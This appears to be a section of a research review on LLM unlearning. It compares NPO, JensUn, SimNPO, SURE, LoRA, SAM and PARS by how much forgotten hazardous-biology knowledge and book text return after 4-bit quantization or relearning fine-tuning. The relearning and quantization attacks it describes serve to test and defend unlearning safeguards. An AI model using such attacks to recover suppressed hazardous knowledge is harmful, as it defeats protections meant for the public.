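Two teams applied NPO to the same base model and got accuracies of 29.5% and 51.2% on the same hazardous-biology questions, so the loss alone does not determine how much a model forgets. It may not determine how much an attacker can recover either.

Most NPO training runs share four features that might leave facts recoverable. The loss levels off as answers become unlikely, the learning rate is small (about 10⁻⁵), a retain loss keeps the model near its old behaviour, and the objective doesn't directly constrain hidden states. Separating their effects requires changing one feature while holding the others fixed, which few studies do exactly. Taken together, the studies still suggest that small updates explain most of the return of facts after 4-bit rounding, and that the levelling off of the loss explains little of it. The cause of their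 return after fine-tuning is less clear.

### Swapping the loss and the retain term

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran their rounding experiment with gradient ascent, which has no floor, as well as NPO. If NPO's floor were the problem, forgotten text should return after NPO but not after gradient ascent. These are the VerbMem scores before and after 4-bit rounding:

| Retain loss | News: gradient ascent | News: NPO | Books: gradient ascent | Books: NPO |
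|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| GDR | 0.0 → 25.0 | 0.3 → 33.2 | 0.0 → 17.9 | 0.4 → 66.0 |
| KLR | 14.1 → 33.8 | 16.6 → 34.1 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 12.4 → 70.9 |

For comparison, the rounded original model scored 34.2 on News and 85.3 on Books, and the rounded retrained model scored 18.5 and 13.6.

With KLR, about as much text returned after gradient ascent as after NPO. With GDR, less returned after gradient ascent, and much less on Books. The Books comparison is confounded, though, because the weight on the retain loss was 300 for NPO and 100 for gradient ascent. The gradient ascent model also regained its ability to answer questions about the books, with KnowMem rising from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the rounded original's 36.8. On News, where every retain loss had a weight of 1, KnowMem after rounding was 50.1 for gradient ascent with GDR and 51.4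 for NPO with GDR. Removing the floor therefore doesn't stop knowledge from returning, though it may reduce how much text comes back word for word.

The table is weak evidence against the retain loss, even though far more text returned with it than without it. The models trained without it had lost the ability to write sensible answers, and the gradient ascent model still had a utility of zero after rounding. A model in that state can't recite anything, whatever its weights contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss matters because it keeps the weights close to where they started.

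A later result also suggests that the two losses are not at fault. When Abitante and colleagues used gradient ascent with KLR on Books, recitation was 0.0 before and after rounding. In 2024, rounding had raised recitation from 13.0 to 75.6 with the same combination, so something else in the training must explain the difference.

### Other losses with a floor

JensUn, the method by Singh and colleagues that trains a model to answer "No idea", shows that a loss with a floor can produce forgetting that lasts. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token distribution P and a target Q that puts all its probability on the refusal:

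JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Singh and colleagues also trained a model towards the same refusal using only the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Both losses reach their minimum of zero once the model always refuses.

They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the retain set, which doesn't contain the forgotten answers. After 400 steps of unlearning, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten questions to 53% for gradient ascent with a retain loss, 51% for KL and 3% for JensUn. KL and JensUn both have a floor, but KL did about as badly as gradient ascent, which has none, so the floor can't explain why accuracy stayed low for JensUn.

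The two refusal losses differ in how hard they push at the start. If the model gives the refusal token a probability of q, the sizes of the gradients with respect to the logits are

KL: 2(1 − q)

JSD: q(1 − q) · log((1 + q) / q)

When q is 0.001, these come to about 2.0 for KL and 0.007 for JensUn. JensUn therefore makes small changes at first, while KL makes large ones before the retain loss has anything to correct. Singh and colleagues argue that this early imbalance does lasting damage. NPO also starts at full strength, since its gradient weight is 1 at the first step.

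Training time mattered as well. When JensUn ran for 200 unlearning steps instead of 400, with the same loss, fine-tuning on the retain set raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten questions to 23%.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics. Accuracy on the other three topics reached 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Accuracy on retained questions fell fairly little, from 60.1% to 56.0%, and a judge rated the model's general answers almost as good as the original's. A strong tendency to refuse could also produce these results, so they don't establish that the facts are gone.

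SimNPO removes a different part of the NPO loss, the comparison with the original model. Fan, Liu and colleagues argue that this comparison spreads the training badly. On TOFU's 5% task, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 for the shorter half. SimNPO gives each answer a gradient weight of

w = (2 / |y|) · π^(β/|y|) / (1 + π^(β/|y|))

where π is the current probability of the answer and |y| is its length in tokens. Short answers therefore get more of the training early on.

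When they fine-tuned both models on a fifth of the forget set, SimNPO's forget quality fell more slowly than NPO's. NPO did worst when the fine-tuning used the shortest answers, which fits their argument. But the relearning test on MUSE News in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* had the opposite result, and forgotten text also returned when Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the weights of their SimNPO models. The comparison with the original model affects which answers NPO forgets best, but dropping it doesn't make the forgetting permanent.

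Di Gennaro and colleagues object more broadly that gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all specify what should become less likely but not what should replace it. JensUn specifies a replacement, but so does the KL method, whose forgetting did not last.

### Larger steps on fewer modules

If small updates cause the return after rounding, larger ones should prevent it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with a procedure called SURE, which raises the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual value. Steps of that size can wreck a model, so SURE applies them only to some of its modules, such as the attention or feed-forward component of a layer. Before training, it gives each module i a score,

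s_i = ‖ gradient of the forgetting loss with respect to the weights of module i ‖

and then updates only the modules with the highest scores. The rest stay frozen. For NPO with GDR on Books, it trained roughly the top 1% of modules, and for NPO with KLR the top 10%. These are the scores before and after 4-bit rounding:

| Model (Books) | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
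| NPO with GDR | 3.2 → 66.0 | 27.4 → 31.9 | 57.0 → 53.2 |
| NPO with GDR and SURE | 0.0 → 0.0 | 31.2 → 24.4 | 46.1 → 43.2 |
| NPO with KLR | 22.6 → 70.9 | 22.7 → 34.2 | 50.9 → 50.4 |
| NPO with KLR and SURE | 17.6 → 16.1 | 37.8 → 36.9 | 49.4 → 34.9 |

(The starting scores for NPO without SURE come from the later of the paper's two inconsistent tables.)

The GDR rows are the better comparison because the loss, the retain loss and its weight of 300 were the same in both. After rounding, recitation was 66.0 without the larger steps on a few modules, but stayed at zero with them. So neither the NPO loss nor the retain loss is enough to bring the text back. Retain-set knowledge after rounding was ten points lower with the larger steps, at 43.2 instead of 53.2.

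SURE had much less effect on question answering. With KLR, the rounded unlearned model scored 36.9 on questions about the forgotten books, and the rounded original scored 36.8. SURE stopped the model from reciting the novels but did not make it worse at answering questions about them.

The size of the steps seems to matter more than the choice of modules. On News, the team varied the share of modules that SURE updated from 50% to 1%, and the text did not return after rounding in any version. Selecting modules mainly protects utility. When the team trained all the modules at 10⁻⁴ on Books, NPO with KLR could no longer answer any retain-set questions. NPO with GDR still scored 54.2 there, but its score on TriviaQA, a set of general factual questions, fell to 3.0, compared with 9.1 for the original model and 7.3 with SURE.

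The storage fault that Yuan and Yuan found may explain why a tenfold increase in the learning rate matters so much. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the 16-bit format discards most updates to weights larger than about 0.004. This cutoff grows in proportion to the learning rate, so at 10⁻⁴ it would be about 0.04, and nearly all the weights in a model of this kind should fall below it. SURE may therefore work partly by avoiding the fault.

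These results do not show that SURE removes knowledge. On News, its version of NPO with GDR scored 21.1 on recitation after rounding, not far from the rounded retrained model's 18.5. But its PrivLeak score was −99.6, compared with about zero for the retrained model and −99.8 for the original, so an outsider could tell that the model had trained on those articles about as easily as before the unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

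### Low-rank adapters

Abitante and colleagues get larger updates in another way, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adjusting so few numbers allows a much higher learning rate, here 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴. The team merged the adapters into the model and then rounded the merged weights.

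LoRA concentrates the update in a few directions but still changes almost every entry of the weight matrix, because the update is the product of B and A. Changes along a shared direction reinforce one another when the layer computes its output, while rounding errors mostly cancel. The higher learning rate also makes each change larger, so more weights round to a different value.

The storage fault should also affect adapters less. An adapter can accumulate many small steps in its own matrices, and the merge then adds the total to each weight at once. A hundred steps of 0.00001 would each be lost if added separately to a weight of 0.02, but their sum of 0.001 is large enough to change the weight.

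The results before and after 4-bit rounding are mixed:

| Model | Books: VerbMem | Books: utility | News: VerbMem | News: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with GDR, all weights | 54.6 → 41.2 | 60.1 → 50.2 | 26.9 → 23.9 | 48.9 → 44.0 |
| NPO with GDR, LoRA | 22.7 → 20.3 | 59.7 → 58.1 | 46.4 → 37.8 | 48.6 → 46.4 |
| NPO with KLR, all weights | 51.4 → 38.7 | 60.3 → 48.5 | 24.0 → 22.1 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
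| NPO with KLR, LoRA | 16.8 → 17.0 | 41.8 → 42.0 | 35.7 → 28.2 | 40.9 → 40.0 |

On Books, the adapters produced much more forgetting than ordinary training did, and rounding did not undo it. Utility barely fell with GDR, but with KLR it fell 18 points before rounding. On News, the adapters produced less forgetting than ordinary training.

The study by Abitante and colleagues can't show that LoRA prevents forgotten text from returning, because no text returned in the models trained without LoRA either. The study used the same retain weights with and without LoRA, but LoRA changes both the learning rate and the directions in which the model's weights can move, so we can't tell which caused the extra forgetting.

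### Training for flatness

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a chosen direction, so large updates may not protect against it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, looked instead for weights whose forgetting survives small changes. They combined NPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its weights:

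min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ) ]

Here δ is the change, ρ is its largest allowed size and λ is the weight on the retain loss. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the forgetting loss, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises that loss fastest, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then uses this second gradient to update the original weights. To a first approximation, the forgetting part of the objective becomes

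L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

so training favours regions where the loss is flat.

They tested this on WMDP's biology questions with Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few samples from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on the questions. Another version, weight averaging, uses the mean of the weights from several points in training:

| Fine-tuning | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with weight averaging |
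|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 samples, 1 pass | 43% | 30% | 31% |
| 20 samples, 2 passes | 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 20 samples, 3 passes | 63% | 41% | 57% |
| 40 samples, 1 pass | 61% | 50% | 55% |
| 60 samples, 1 pass | 63% | 55% | 60% |

The original model gets about 64%. Forty samples can't have taught the NPO model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The same goes for the SAM model, which recovered more slowly but still reached 55% after 60 samples.

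SAM lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44% to 42%. Weight averaging did not lower it. NPO had already caused most of the drop, since the original model scored about 58% in other tests.

Adding SAM to RMU, and to gradient ascent with a retain loss, also slowed relearning, so a sharp loss surface is not unique to NPO. When Fan, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated news, mathematics problems or film reviews, more of the forgetting persisted with NPO and SAM than with plain NPO. Optimized prompts partly reversed the forgetting from plain NPO but reversed none of it when SAM was added.

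Flatness may not be the whole explanation. The team set ρ to 0.01, which moves each weight by only about 10⁻⁷ when spread over 7 billion weights. One training step that moved every weight by 10⁻⁵ would be about 80 times as long. The penalty can also shrink without any flattening, because NPO's gradient fades as an answer becomes less probable. Some of SAM's benefit might therefore come from stronger suppression.

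Later studies have found less benefit from SAM. On MUSE News, where Fan, Jia and colleagues had reported an improvement, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found that a model trained using NPO with SAM recited almost exactly as much text after relearning as one trained using plain NPO. SAM also failed to stop historical facts from returning in Singh and colleagues' test. SAM may delay recovery when the attacker has very little data, as in the WMDP test with 20 samples, but make little difference otherwise.

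### A penalty on hidden states

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a method called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), which supplies the missing term for hidden states. It keeps the NPO loss, ordinary training on the retain set and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. To these it adds a penalty based on probes:

min over θ of [ L_NPO + a · L_retain − (b/n) · Σ P_ℓ ]

P_ℓ is the best layer-ℓ probe's prediction loss on the forget set, n is the number of layers with a probe, and a and b are weights. A probe's loss is low when it can easily decode the forgotten text, so subtracting the probe losses rewards the model for hidden states that even a well-trained probe can't decode. For MUSE News, the team attached probes to four of the last eight layers.

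They compared PARS with NPO, SURE and SAM on MUSE News. The arrows show the effect of 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, and leak@64 is the best score among 64 sampled answers:

| Method | VerbMem | KnowMem | leak@64 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 88.7 | 40.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
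| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

PARS clearly resisted relearning best, and its utility was almost the same as NPO's. By these figures, it recited 35% less than SAM after fine-tuning and scored 10% lower on the questions. The paper's text reports gains over SAM of 61% and 19%, which do not follow from the table. It also claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the table for that benchmark shows that 13% of the PARS model's answers still implied the correct one.

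PARS may have removed much of the articles' wording, since a VerbMem of 26.8 is not far above the roughly 20 that models retrained without the articles score before any fine-tuning. It had much less effect on the model's knowledge of the facts. Even before relearning, the PARS model scored 40.1 on questions about the articles, compared with about 33 for a retrained model.

The benefit also disappeared on TOFU after relearning. The share of answers that implied the correct one was 13.0% for PARS and 18.6% for NPO before relearning, but 20.4% for both afterwards. The extra probes added about two hours to training runs that had taken one to two hours, and increased memory use by 15% on News and 50% on TOFU.

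The SURE row shows that a method can resist one test and give little protection against another. SURE was designed to survive rounding and did so on these same news articles, but fine-tuning brought back almost as much text as it did after plain NPO. SAM was designed to resist relearning but gave no protection against it here, although it leaked less than NPO under repeated sampling.

Using a loss that targets hidden states does not guarantee that unlearning survives rounding either. RMU works on a model's activations, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised an RMU-trained model's score for reciting the Harry Potter books from 14.2 to 50.5. Its score on retain-set questions also rose, from zero to 41.8, so rounding undid the damage along with the forgetting. PARS uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rate at which rounding undid NPO in 2024, and its developers did not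 test whether its effect survives at 4 bits.
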